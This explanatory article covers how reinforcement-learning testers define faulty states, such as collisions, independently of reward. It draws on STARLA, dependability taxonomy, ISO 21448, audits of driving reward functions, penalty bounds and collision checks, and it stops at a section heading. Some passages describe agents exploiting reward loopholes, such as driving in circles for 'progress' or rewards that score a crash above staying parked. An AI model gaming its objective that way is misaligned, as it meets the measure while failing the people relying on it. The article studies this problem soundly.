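# Faulty states in reinforcement learning: counting violated requirements, such as collisions, as faults whatever the reward

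## What is a faulty state, and how does it differ from a low reward?

In testing reinforcement-learning systems, a faulty state is one that violates a stated requirement. The standard example is an autonomous car that must not hit obstacles. Once the car touches one, it is in a faulty state, however high its reward so far. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) gave this definition in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* while building STARLA, a method that searches for runs in which a trained system breaks its requirements.

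Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to make the total reward as large as possible. It accounts for a safety requirement only if a developer builds that requirement into the reward, and even then the requirement is one contribution to the total. A trained agent can therefore collect a high reward and still violate a requirement. The definition of a faulty state concerns only whether the agent kept the requirements, regardless of how much reward it collected.

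### States, episodes and the two kinds of faulty episode

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and a reward function gives the immediate reward. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. Training produces a policy, which is the rule that picks an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, so nobody can find the states it handles badly by reading it through.

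An episode is one run of the policy, a finite sequence of states, each paired with an action, from an initial state to an end state. Its accumulated reward is the undiscounted sum of its rewards. Zolfagharian and colleagues define an end state as one in which the agent can take no further action. They call an episode valid if the transition function allows every state in it to be reached from the initial one, and executable if the policy, starting from the same initial state, would choose the same actions. Both conditions matter to a tester because a sequence of states that ends in a crash is evidence against a policy only if that policy could produce it.

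Testers define a list of requirements, each a condition that an observer can check. A state is faulty if at least one requirement does not hold in it, regardless of the reward accumulated so far. A violation occurs when a requirement stops holding, which puts the system in a faulty state.

From states Zolfagharian and colleagues move to whole episodes, and they distinguish two kinds of faulty episode:

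- An episode has a *functional fault* if it contains a faulty state.
- An episode has a *reward fault* if its accumulated reward falls below a threshold, written τ, that the tester chooses beforehand.

(Their wording has "less than" the threshold, while their formula also counts a reward exactly equal to it. The difference is usually harmless, though the highway example below has a case where it isn't.)

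An episode contains a faulty state if the agent violates a requirement at any point, for example by crashing a car, whereas it has a low reward if its total reward falls below a chosen threshold. High rewards in one part of the episode can make up for low rewards in another, but ninety-nine states without a collision do not cancel one with a collision. An episode can therefore have a faulty state, a low reward, both or neither.

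Zolfagharian and colleagues also remark that a faulty state is "often" an end state. It isn't always one, because a car that drives through a stop sign has broken a requirement but can keep driving. An end state also need not be faulty, since an episode can end harmlessly when its time runs out.

Cart-Pole, one of the two small problems on which the testers tried their method, shows that a functional fault can occur without a low reward, and vice versa. The agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns +1 for every step in which the pole is upright. An episode ends if the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, or after 200 steps. The testers count only the first of these endings as a functional fault, because a cart running off its track can cause damage, whereas a falling pole is a normal way for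 the exercise to finish. A cart that balances its pole for 180 steps and then leaves the track has a functional fault and a reward of roughly 180, well above the 124 that their trained agent averaged. A cart whose pole drops at step 20 has a reward of about 20 and no functional fault. The simulator ends both episodes, but only the first violates a requirement that the testers wrote.

In their second problem, Mountain Car, a functional fault does bring a bad score, because the designers set up the reward that way. An underpowered car has to rock itself out of a valley and loses one point per step. In their modified version, crossing the left-hand border is a functional fault, and it ends the episode with the lowest possible reward.

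### Four drives on a highway

Zolfagharian and colleagues use the running example of a car that cruises on a highway, guided by a front camera. The car can turn left, turn right, go straight or do nothing. It receives +1 for each time step in which it travels above 60 miles per hour and −1 for each step below that speed. The episode ends after 10 seconds or at a collision, whichever comes first. A faulty state here is one in which a collision occurs. The reward depends only on speed, so the collision itself brings no penalty.

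The example doesn't give the length of a time step, so the table below assumes ten steps per second, which makes a full episode 100 steps long. It also assumes a threshold of 50 for the reward fault. Neither the step rate nor the threshold comes from Zolfagharian and colleagues.

| Episode | Steps driven | Accumulated reward | Faulty state? | Reward at or below 50? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
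| Fast, no collision | 100 | +100 | No | No | No fault |
| Fast, collision after 9.5 seconds | 95 | +95 | Yes | No | Functional fault only |
| Slow, no collision | 100 | −100 | No | Yes | Reward fault only |
| Slow, collision after 3 seconds | 30 | −30 | Yes | Yes | Both |

The fast car that crashes has lost five points out of a possible hundred. Judged by reward alone it is nearly perfect, and it is far better than the slow car that arrives intact. (The slow car that crashes also outscores the slow car that doesn't, because the crash stops the penalties early.)

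In this example, no score threshold separates the two drives with a collision from the two without. A threshold that flags the fast collision has to be at least 95, so it also flags the slow, safe drive at −100. A threshold low enough to pass the slow, safe drive also passes both collisions.

Moving the threshold mostly changes which collisions also happen to have a low reward. For a car that stays above 60 miles per hour, the accumulated reward is the number of steps before impact. With a threshold of 50, a crash in the first five seconds is also a reward fault and a crash at six seconds isn't, however severe either crash is.

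Zolfagharian and colleagues mention 100 as a possible threshold, and their example of a reward fault is a car that drives at 25 miles per hour throughout. With ten steps per second, 100 would also be the maximum score. Their wording counts only rewards below the threshold as faults, so a flawless drive that scores 100 would not be one, but their formula also includes rewards equal to the threshold, which would make every possible episode a reward fault. With shorter time steps, a full episode could earn more than 100 and avoid this problem. Whether an episode is a reward fault therefore depends partly on choices, such as the step length, that are unrelated to the quality of the driving. A tester who changes the reward scale also has to reset the threshold, but doesn't have to adjust the collision check.

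Zolfagharian, who helped introduce these definitions, repeats them and the highway example in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024). That work also gives a car that runs a red light as an example of a functional fault, and a car that reaches its destination late as an example of a reward fault. Both works then look only for functional faults, on the ground that these are more critical.

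### What the word "fault" refers to

Calling a collision a "fault" will sound odd to an engineer from outside this field. In the study of dependable systems, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *fault* as the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service.

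Suppose that the highway car's network has learned to treat a pale lorry against a bright sky as open road. This flaw is a fault, and it stays dormant until the car meets such a lorry. The fault then becomes active and the network computes wrong internal values, which is an error. When the error reaches the output as the action "go straight", the policy, as one component of the car, has failed. A component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it, and the car itself fails when it hits the lorry. For a driver behind who depended on the car to keep moving, the car's failure is an external fault. Whether something is a fault or a failure therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system.

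In this vocabulary, a violation is a failure, and the nearest equivalent of a faulty state is an error that has become visible outside the system. A "functional fault" is an episode in which a failure occurred. The name is unfortunate because it gives no information about causes, but it is established in this line of testing work.

A faulty state does not correspond exactly to a failure as Avižienis and colleagues define it. They define failure by what the system is meant to do, which may differ from what somebody wrote down. A system can meet its written specification and still fail its users, in which case the failure exposes a "specification fault". They accept that failures defined this way can be disputable and may take judgment to identify. A faulty state exists only relative to the requirements on the tester's list. If the list doesn't require the car to stay off the hard shoulder,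 a car on the hard shoulder is not in a faulty state, though its passengers may reasonably feel that something has gone wrong. This makes faulty states easy to check for, but the value of any count of them depends on how good the list is.

The other mismatch is that "failure" is the broader term. Avižienis and colleagues include performance in the description of what a system should do, so a car that crawls along a highway at 25 miles per hour and a Cart-Pole agent that drops its pole have plausibly failed too. They classify failures by their consequences. The harm from a minor failure is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic failure is orders of magnitude, or even incommensurably, greater. A late arrival would normally be minor and a highway collision catastrophic. The division between reward faults and functional faults often falls in about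 the same place, but it uses a different criterion. A functional fault need not be catastrophic, because a requirement can concern something trivial.

Zolfagharian and colleagues use "fault" in three ways. Their introduction describes a fault as a problem in the policy that may lead to the agent's failure during execution, which agrees with the older usage. A little later, they say a functional fault happens when the agent takes an action that leads to an unsafe state. Their formal definitions treat a fault as a type of episode, which is what the STARLA experiments count. The three meanings refer to different points in one chain of causes, and readers who see a count of "faults" in this literature should check which was counted.

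### Mistakes in the code, and actions that misfire

Other researchers on reinforcement learning reserve the word "fault" for causes, though they have different causes in mind. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) use it for programming mistakes. They reviewed 761 posts and issue reports from Stack Overflow and GitHub, and derived eleven types of fault from 27 faulty examples. In their introductory example, a developer trained an agent on Cart-Pole, but its reward stuck at a mediocre level. The developer had forgotten exploration, so the agent never tried a random action to learn what would happen and always took the one its network rated highest. The accepted repair made the agent act at random with a probability that starts at one and halves every thirty episodes.

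In that example, the low reward is a symptom of the fault, which is the missing lines of code. Zolfagharian and colleagues would call the low reward itself a fault. Given a suitable threshold, they would count every low-reward episode as a reward fault, whatever caused it.

*μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) adds to the list the mistakes that developers make when they use ready-made learning software instead of writing the algorithms themselves. The study analysed 2,787 posts and used the results to build a tool that plants such mistakes in programs to measure how well a set of tests exposes them. Several of its categories concern the reward function, including one for functions that are suboptimal for the task and one for functions that do not account for everything the agent might do. The highway example arguably belongs in the second category, since its reward has no term for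 collisions. If so, the reward function used to identify reward faults can itself be faulty. The crashed car's +95 is an accurate sum of badly chosen rewards, which is one practical reason for wanting a check that does not depend on the reward.

*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) examines faults in which the policy picks one action and the machine carries out another. These can occur even when the code and the policy are both sound. The paper models them with "fault modes", functions that take the action chosen by the policy and return the one actually carried out, which is sometimes the same. A fault can be persistent, occurring at every step, or intermittent, occurring with some probability. The policy does not detect the fault, so it continues from each unexpected state as if that state were a normal result of its last action.

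Natan and colleagues pose a diagnosis task, which is to work back from a record of observed states to the action that misfired. They supply recorded runs from seven standard problems, including Cart-Pole and Mountain Car. If the command "left" came out as "right" in a Cart-Pole run and the cart rolled off its track, Natan and colleagues would call the swapped command the fault, while Zolfagharian and colleagues would call the cart being beyond the edge the faulty state. That state would be just as faulty if every command had gone through correctly and the policy had steered the cart there. A command can also misfire once without leading to a faulty state, if the policy recovers and the episode finishes with every requirement intact.

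### Hazards without a malfunction

The car industry has had to deal with the same ambiguity. Its older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems, and it assumes that the intended behaviour of those systems is safe. That assumption is doubtful for a vehicle that has to interpret its surroundings, because a camera system can work as designed and still mistake a shadow for a wall.

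The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) addresses this case in a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Its introduction acknowledges that a system can behave hazardously without the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. Its examples are an inability to perceive the environment correctly and unexpected behaviour of a decision-making algorithm, and it adds that these factors are particularly relevant where machine learning is involved. ISO calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be an insufficiency of specification, such as an incomplete rule for the distance a cruise control must keep, or a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor with too short a range.

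An insufficiency causes harm only when a *triggering condition* in the surroundings activates it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the open highway. The poor recognition is the insufficiency, and the circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition. Avižienis and colleagues make a similar distinction between dormant and active faults. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because the measures against them differ. This boundary may change, as ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

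The standard also differs in its goal, which is the absence of *unreasonable risk*. It allows a manufacturer to express this as a rate, such as one accident per a certain number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A fleet could meet such a criterion and still have collisions. Each collision would put a car in a faulty state, because the definition applies to a single moment of a drive, however rare such moments are.

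A learned policy can run exactly as its developers built it, on working hardware, and still drive a car into an obstacle. There may then be no fault under ISO 26262, though there is probably a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, which someone has to trace. A tester using Zolfagharian and colleagues' definition can record a faulty state before that investigation begins, because the violated requirement concerns only the car and the obstacle.

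## Why does a violation count as a fault even when the reward is high?

The definition of a faulty state applies "regardless of the accumulated reward". A developer might reasonably ask why a separate list of requirements is needed if the reward already measures how well a car drives.

The reward alone can mislead a tester because points earned elsewhere can offset a collision, the reward may contain terms that exist only to speed up learning, and a test that reuses the training objective repeats any mistake in it. The main objection is that a developer could make the collision penalty so large that the reward would be enough to identify a fault. This is partly right, and how far it holds depends mostly on the role of chance.

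### How a sum lets gains offset a collision

The fast car in the highway example scored +95 despite its collision because the reward had no term for collisions. Adding such a term doesn't necessarily help. If the developer subtracts 50 points for a collision, the crashed car still scores 45, far above the −100 of the slow car that arrives intact. If the drive lasts a minute instead of ten seconds, a fast car that crashes after 59 seconds scores 540 even after the penalty. The same penalty therefore matters less on a longer trip, even though the crash is just as severe.

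Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car whose reward depends on arrival time. If the car ignores stop signs, it arrives sooner and scores higher. They add that such an episode can have an acceptable reward even if the developer penalises unsafe actions.

Developers of driving agents usually calculate the reward as a weighted sum of several terms. *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024) is a typical case, with weights of 1 for anticipated risk, 2 for progress, 0.5 for road position, and 100 each for speeding and collisions. The two large weights are meant to prevent violations, but whether they do depends on how much reward the car can collect from the other terms before it crashes, which nobody can tell from the weights alone. Speeding also has the same weight as a collision, though few people would consider the two equally bad.

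Another approach changes the form of the reward. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a "reward automaton", a small state machine that tracks what has happened during a drive. After an unsafe event, no part of the reward can increase, so later progress can't make up for the penalty. Before training starts, the designer can check this property with a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a model. But the car can still keep the points it collected before the event, so the size of the penalty still matters when a car drives well for nine seconds and then crashes.

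Because rewards are summed, a run that includes a collision can still have a high total. Whether it does depends on the reward values the developer chooses.

### Rewards that help learning but do not state the goal

A car rewarded only on arrival gets no guidance for most of its trip. Early in training it may never arrive, and then it has no reward to learn from. Developers therefore often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for behaviour that tends to accompany good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. This can make learning much faster, but the total reward then reflects both the outcomes people care about and hints on how to achieve them.

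Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined how common reward shaping was in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They confidently judged that 13 used it, two more arguably did, and four did not. Some of the rewards encouraged overtaking, and others penalised changing lanes or steering anywhere but straight ahead. Such rewards can be harmful. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

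Some shaping methods guarantee that the added rewards don't change the best policy, provided that the designer specifies the true reward separately. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to the researchers behind them. Eight of the ten used shaping, and none of these eight stated which terms were shaping and which expressed the actual goal. The researchers behind eight papers also explained how they had chosen their rewards, and all of them had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. The weight on collisions therefore probably reflects what worked for one learning algorithm in one simulator, rather than anyone's view of how bad a collision is.

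From this work they drew up eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four shows a flaw, while failing one of the others is a warning:

- *Unsafe shaping*: the reward includes guidance on how to behave, with no guarantee that this is harmless.
- *Wrong preferences*: people agree that one drive is better than another, but the reward ranks them the other way round.
- *Wrong risk tolerance*: the reward favours gambles that people would refuse.
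- *Loopholes*: an agent can collect reward through undesirable behaviour, for example by driving in circles to earn "progress" repeatedly.
- *Missing attributes*: the reward ignores an outcome that matters, such as the comfort of passengers.
- *Redundant attributes*: two terms count the same outcome, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both include the damage to the car.
- *Trial-and-error design*: the designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's results.
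- *Incomplete description*: a publication leaves out the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode.

Only one of the ten papers passed the last of these checks. The checks on preferences and risk tolerance are the most relevant to faulty states, because they compare a drive that ends in a collision with not driving.

#### Crashing compared with staying parked

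To check the rewards against people's preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. They assumed that anyone with a stake would choose the parked car over a certain collision. They could calculate the totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher total.

The table shows five of the nine. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator that its developers published with their own learning agent. CIRL is an agent that first imitates human drivers and then improves by reinforcement learning. The planner chooses manoeuvres at one level and plans the car's exact path at another. The last two agents learned to cross intersections with a blocked view and to drive through crowds.

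| Agent | Penalty for a collision | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original agent | At most 0.00002, for damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL | 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Two-level planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Intersection agent | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (crowds) | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

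(For LeTS-Drive, the appendix prints −515.71 for the crash. That figure leaves out the speed term, but the published result for risk tolerance includes it, as does the table.)

CARLA's original agent earned one point per metre of progress, so the penalty for the largest possible damage equalled the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. At 60 km/h, the CIRL agent earned 60 points every tenth of a second, so it made up the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in less than a fifth of a second. In the two-level planner, the penalty for a collision was the same as for running out of time.

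These figures don't mean that the agents learned to crash on purpose. In all five rows the car scores highest if it arrives, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the reward for the rest of it. An agent that can drive well therefore has a reason to avoid collisions even when the penalty is tiny. The problem arises when the agent can't drive well enough and should stay put. The totals rest on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting. One of the seven rewards that favoured the crash also came from a racing video game, to which road standards don't apply. In most cases, though, the gaps are too wide for small corrections to close.

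#### How much risk a reward function tolerates

Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions about speed and distance would change the totals but not the order of the outcomes. The two rewards that ranked the parked car above the crash then faced the check on risk tolerance. It asks how likely a safe arrival must be before setting off scores as well, on average, as staying parked. For the intersection agent, the parked car scores −1, an arrival 0.8 and a crash −10.1. If p is the probability of arriving, the two options are equal when

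−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five arrivals for every crash. On a route of some 20 metres, this amounts to one collision every 0.11 km. For LeTS-Drive the balance lies at about 25 arrivals per crash, or one collision every 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels per collision. Their estimate is about 2,000 times the LeTS-Drive figure, which implies roughly 2,000 km per collision. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that.

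They also consider a defence of such lenient rewards. If the penalty is very large, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that it should not drive, and so never get the practice it needs. They reply that developers can start from a reasonably good policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The lenient penalty is then a temporary training aid, and nobody should use it to judge the finished agent.

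Knox and colleagues' audit covers rewards that are now several years old. Zhu and Zhao (2021) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*. They found that designers chose rewards, and the rest of the problem set-up, by experience and without theoretical support, and that small changes could produce very different driving.

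A newer review, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner's *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), suggests that much of this persisted. It found that the simplest safety term was still a fixed, hand-set penalty. Such a penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of all the other terms, and it is often the same for a scrape at walking pace as for a high-speed collision with a pedestrian. The review also warns that progress rewards can still lead an agent to prefer crashing over waiting, and it calls for a framework to validate reward functions. Because it classifies the terms that designers used, it is weaker evidence on how crashing would score against staying parked under newer rewards.

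### When a test repeats the mistakes of training

Even a carefully designed objective can leave something out. A tester who scores the finished policy with the same objective won't notice the omission, because the policy did well on what the objective measures.

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested this concern on a J-turn, in which a car drives backwards, spins through 180 degrees and continues forwards. The controller, G-Maneuver, follows a schedule of steering and pedal commands, which language-model agents tuned by revising the commands after each simulated trial. This is not strictly reinforcement learning, but the tuning objective would serve as a reward with its sign reversed. It penalised error in the final heading, collisions and jerky movement. It did not distinguish a car that had settled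 from one that was still spinning or sliding as it passed the right heading.

The developers had reported a success rate of 90.11% on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 simulated trials in which they varied the weather, the wait before the manoeuvre and the points at which the controller switches phases. They also varied the time of day and the length of the run after the manoeuvre, neither of which should matter. The car completed the reversal to within 10 degrees in 215 trials, or 18.7%. They then required the car to have nearly stopped rotating and sliding during the last half second, which was not part of the objective. Of the 215 trials, 20 failed this requirement, leaving 195, or 16.9% of all trials.

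The fall from 90.11% to 16.9% is poor evidence for a separate requirement, because changed conditions account for about 71 percentage points of it and the added requirement for less than two. The 16.9% also depends on which conditions the testers put into their grid, so it can't be used to estimate how often the controller would fail on a road. Six of the twelve combinations of switching points produced no accepted trial, while in the best combination 56.2% of trials were accepted. No trial passed if the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension.

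The same work also compared the stricter test with the simulator's built-in score, which resembled the training objective. Under the built-in score, a trial counted as a success if the car's final heading was within 25 degrees of a full reversal, even if the car reached that heading after the controller had handed it back. Of the 156 trials that counted as successes, only 80 met the stricter test. A developer who relied on the built-in score would have chosen the combination of switching points with the highest score, 54.2%, although the car never completed the reversal there while the controller was active. The car typically stopped turning at 158 degrees and coasted the rest of the way afterwards.

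The built-in score also made mistakes in the other direction. It rejected 73 trials that met the stricter test, solely because the simulator had raised a collision flag while resetting the scene. A separate check for violations helps only if it is accurate, and a program can misjudge whether a collision occurred. The simulator also calls for caution because it reported sideways forces that no tyre could produce. The evidence from a real car consists of two J-turns, both within 10 degrees of a full reversal.

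### Can a large enough penalty replace the requirement?

All of this leaves the objection standing. Perhaps the rewards above simply had penalties that were too small.

For the highway example, the objection is correct. Before the penalty, a drive of 100 steps scores between −100 and +100. If the penalty for a collision is more than 200 points, a drive's total falls below −100 exactly when it includes a collision. The tester could then find functional faults by looking only at the reward.

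A similar calculation works for tasks without a fixed length. Suppose that each step brings a reward between r_min and r_max, where r_max is not negative, and that the discount factor is g, so a reward t steps ahead counts g^t times as much as one now. A violation ends the episode and costs P points. Now consider an action after which a violation within H steps is unavoidable, such as accelerating when the car can only just stop before a pedestrian. At best, this action brings the highest reward for H steps and then the penalty, for a total of

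r_max(1 − g^H)/(1 − g) − g^H P

A safe alternative brings, at worst, the lowest reward for ever, which adds up to r_min/(1 − g). The penalty is large enough if even the best unsafe outcome scores less than the worst safe one. Rearranging the inequality gives

P > (r_max(1 − g^H) − r_min) / (g^H(1 − g))

For rewards between 0 and 1 and g = 0.99, the penalty must exceed about 10.6 if H is 10, 173 if H is 100 and 15,000 if H is 500. The required penalty grows this quickly because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives H steps later. A penalty of 15,000 points after 500 steps counts for about 99 points when the agent makes its decision.

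At ten steps per second, H = 500 is 50 seconds, far longer than a car needs to brake. If a car needs five seconds to brake, the bound is about 65, which is manageable. Long delays matter more for requirements that fail slowly, such as not running out of charge on a motorway.

The bound also depends on the lowest reward. If rewards range from −1 to 1, as in the highway example, the bound for H = 10 rises from 10.6 to about 121. A safe car may then lose a point at every step, and crashing would stop the losses.

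Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove a closely related result. In their version, a violation leaves the agent stuck in the unsafe state, where it pays a cost C at every step for ever. They show that an optimal policy always takes safe actions, wherever it has one, if

C > (r_max − r_min)/g^H − r_max

A penalty of C at every step adds up to C/(1 − g), so dividing the paper's bound on C by 1 − g gives exactly the bound above. For rewards between 0 and 1, g = 0.99 and H = 10, the paper's C must exceed about 0.106 per step, or the same 10.6 points in total.

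The proof by Thomas and colleagues assumes that each action has a single, certain result. It also concerns the optimal policy, which a learning agent may never reach. In their experiments with four simulated robots, the method that used this penalty earned rewards similar to or higher than those of several other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of the violations, though it still had some. When they set the penalty C by hand, larger values reduced violations further but also slowed learning.

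### What chance changes

On a real road, the same action may cause a collision on one trip and not on another. Suppose a risky policy earns 10 points more per trip than a policy that never collides, but loses 1,000 points for each collision. If it collides on a fraction q of its trips, its average advantage is 10 − 1,000q points per trip. The reward therefore favors the risky policy as long as it collides on fewer than 1% of its trips.

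Raising the penalty to 100,000 lowers the limit to one trip in 10,000, but some limit always remains. Because the penalty is added to the other rewards, gains elsewhere outweigh it if collisions are rare enough. The bound in the previous section avoids this only because it applies to violations that are certain to happen.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to uncertain outcomes in their appendix. They count an action as safe if the lowest achievable probability of a later violation is below some level p. For any other action, they assume that a violation follows within H steps with a probability of at least q. Their bound requires q × g^H to be greater than p. But they also note that q can't exceed p, and since g^H is less than 1, no penalty can satisfy the condition as they wrote it. This is because one action's risk may lie just below p and another's just above it. If the riskier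 action earns more reward by a fixed amount, no finite penalty can offset that advantage when the two risks are almost equal.

A penalty does work if the available policies differ clearly in risk. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal policy minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Their answer, with rewards again between r_min and r_max, is

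(r_max − r_min) × D/C

or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is larger. D is the longest expected time until an episode ends. C, which here has nothing to do with the cost in the previous section, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. It is the smallest difference in that chance between any two policies. (Taken literally, this makes C zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the definition only makes sense for policies that differ in risk.)

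The formula calculates the penalty by dividing the most reward a policy could gain by the smallest difference in risk between policies. With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of 100 steps, the penalty has to be 10,000 if the policies' risks differ by at least one percentage point, and a million if they may differ by as little as 0.01 percentage points. A car can vary its speed and steering continuously, so it has policies whose risks are arbitrarily close. There may then be no finite penalty that makes the safest policy optimal.

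Estimating C is also hard, because it requires knowing the risk of every policy in every state. The practical algorithm by Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore leaves it out. It sets the penalty to the difference between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far, and relies on that estimate growing whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state by accident. They also tested fixed penalties from 0 to 5 points in a small grid world with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were overridden at random. Larger penalties slowed learning, as Thomas and colleagues also saw with their robots.

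A penalty can replace the requirement when outcomes are certain or when policies differ clearly in risk, but neither is likely for a car in traffic.

### Strict priority for safety, and why nobody drives by it

A natural response is to refuse any increase in collision risk, however much reward it brings. Someone who gives safety *strict priority* compares two policies by their probability of a collision, and considers the reward only if the probabilities are equal. In the example above, this person rejects the risky policy whether it collides once in a hundred trips or once in a billion.

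This preference conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory assigns a numerical value to every outcome and ranks gambles by their average value. It assumes the *continuity axiom*: if a person ranks a crash below staying parked, and staying parked below a safe arrival, then at some probability of arriving safely, the person is indifferent between setting off and staying parked. In the calculation for the intersection agent, this probability was 0.835.

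Under strict priority, no probability of arriving makes setting off and staying parked equally good. At 99.9999%, staying parked is better because a small chance of a crash remains. Setting off becomes better only at exactly 100%, so the preference jumps at that point. No finite penalty can reproduce that jump. An infinite penalty can't reproduce strict priority either, because it makes every trip with any risk infinitely bad. It therefore can't distinguish a risk of one in a billion from a risk of one in two, whereas strict priority can.

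The usual objection to giving safety strict priority is that every real driver accepts some risk. Knox and colleagues note that people sometimes refuse to drive when a collision is fairly likely, such as in severe weather, which suggests that on other days they weigh the risk and decide to drive. A car that gave safety strict priority would never leave its parking place if it were safer there than on any road. Governments make such trade-offs explicitly. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes a one-in-a-million reduction in someone's risk of death worth $11.60. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could use such valuations to express a whole driving reward in money.

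I find no good answer to this reply if strict priority means that no risk is ever acceptable.

This objection is less damaging to a weaker position, which allows a car to take risks up to a fixed limit, such as one collision per million kilometres, but not to exceed that limit for any gain. Such a limit breaks the continuity axiom too, since a trip that is attractive just below the limit becomes unacceptable just above it. But people can debate and choose the level of risk at which this jump happens, and the car can leave its parking place. Training methods that use constraints build on this idea.

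A tester can count every collision as a fault without taking either view. The count leaves open how many collisions are tolerable, much as ISO 21448 lets a manufacturer set an acceptable accident rate for a whole fleet. Suppose the risky policy with the 10-point gain has a collision in 0.9% of its trips. A tester who reports only the average reward will record an improvement of one point per trip, while one who counts faulty states will record nine collisions per thousand trips. Whoever decides on the car's release can then judge whether that is too many.

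## How is "must not hit obstacles" written so that it can be checked?

A program counts the collisions across thousands of simulated trips, so it needs a test that returns true or false for any single recorded state. The sentence "must not hit obstacles" is too vague to serve as this test because it doesn't define what an obstacle is or what counts as hitting one. Testers usually start by writing the test, called a *predicate*, and then write a formula for how the predicate must behave over a whole episode.

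### Detecting a collision in a single state

A simulator stores the position, heading and size of every object, so a program can draw each one as a rectangle on the road and look for overlaps:

collision(s) is true if outline(car, s) ∩ outline(o, s) ≠ ∅ for at least one obstacle o

Another option is a contact sensor, which detects touch directly. A third is to measure the distance between the nearest points of two outlines, with negative values for the depth of any overlap, and to count a collision when the distance is zero or less. The distance also shows how close a near miss was. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of measurement to train a driving policy on its own failures. For each simulated drive, it records the smallest signed margin to an obstacle and the time of the first violation. Both are computed from the simulator's states, because a language model's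 account of the failure is hard to verify.

All three tests can miss collisions. A geometric test covers only the objects in the model. For example, *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) gives checkable rules for German intersections but leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and buses for lack of space. A program that uses only those definitions cannot detect a collision with a cyclist.

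Brief contacts can also fall between two time steps. At 30 metres per second, a car 4.5 metres long passes over the spot where a pedestrian stands in about a sixth of a second. In a replayed recording, where nothing stops the car, ten checks per second catch this, but two checks per second miss it about two times in three. Even ten checks per second can miss a briefer contact, such as a clipped corner. Checking the whole area that the car sweeps between steps catches these contacts. The policy in *RefineDrive* plans positions half a second apart, and Sun and colleagues run each plan through a simulator before they check it for collisions.

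The checks can also raise false alarms. Flat outlines overlap when one car drives under a bridge while another drives over it. A contact sensor may react to a kerb, and the simulator in the J-turn trials raised collision flags while resetting the scene. A sensor responds the same way whoever caused the contact, so assigning blame needs a separate rule.

The tester has to define "obstacle", either by listing the kinds of object that count or by setting a minimum height or weight, because sensor data alone can't determine this. A plastic bag and a flattened cardboard box are both objects on the road, but swerving around them may be more dangerous than driving over them. Testers may choose different definitions, so a car that drives over a branch may be in a faulty state under one definition but not another.

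### From one state to a whole drive

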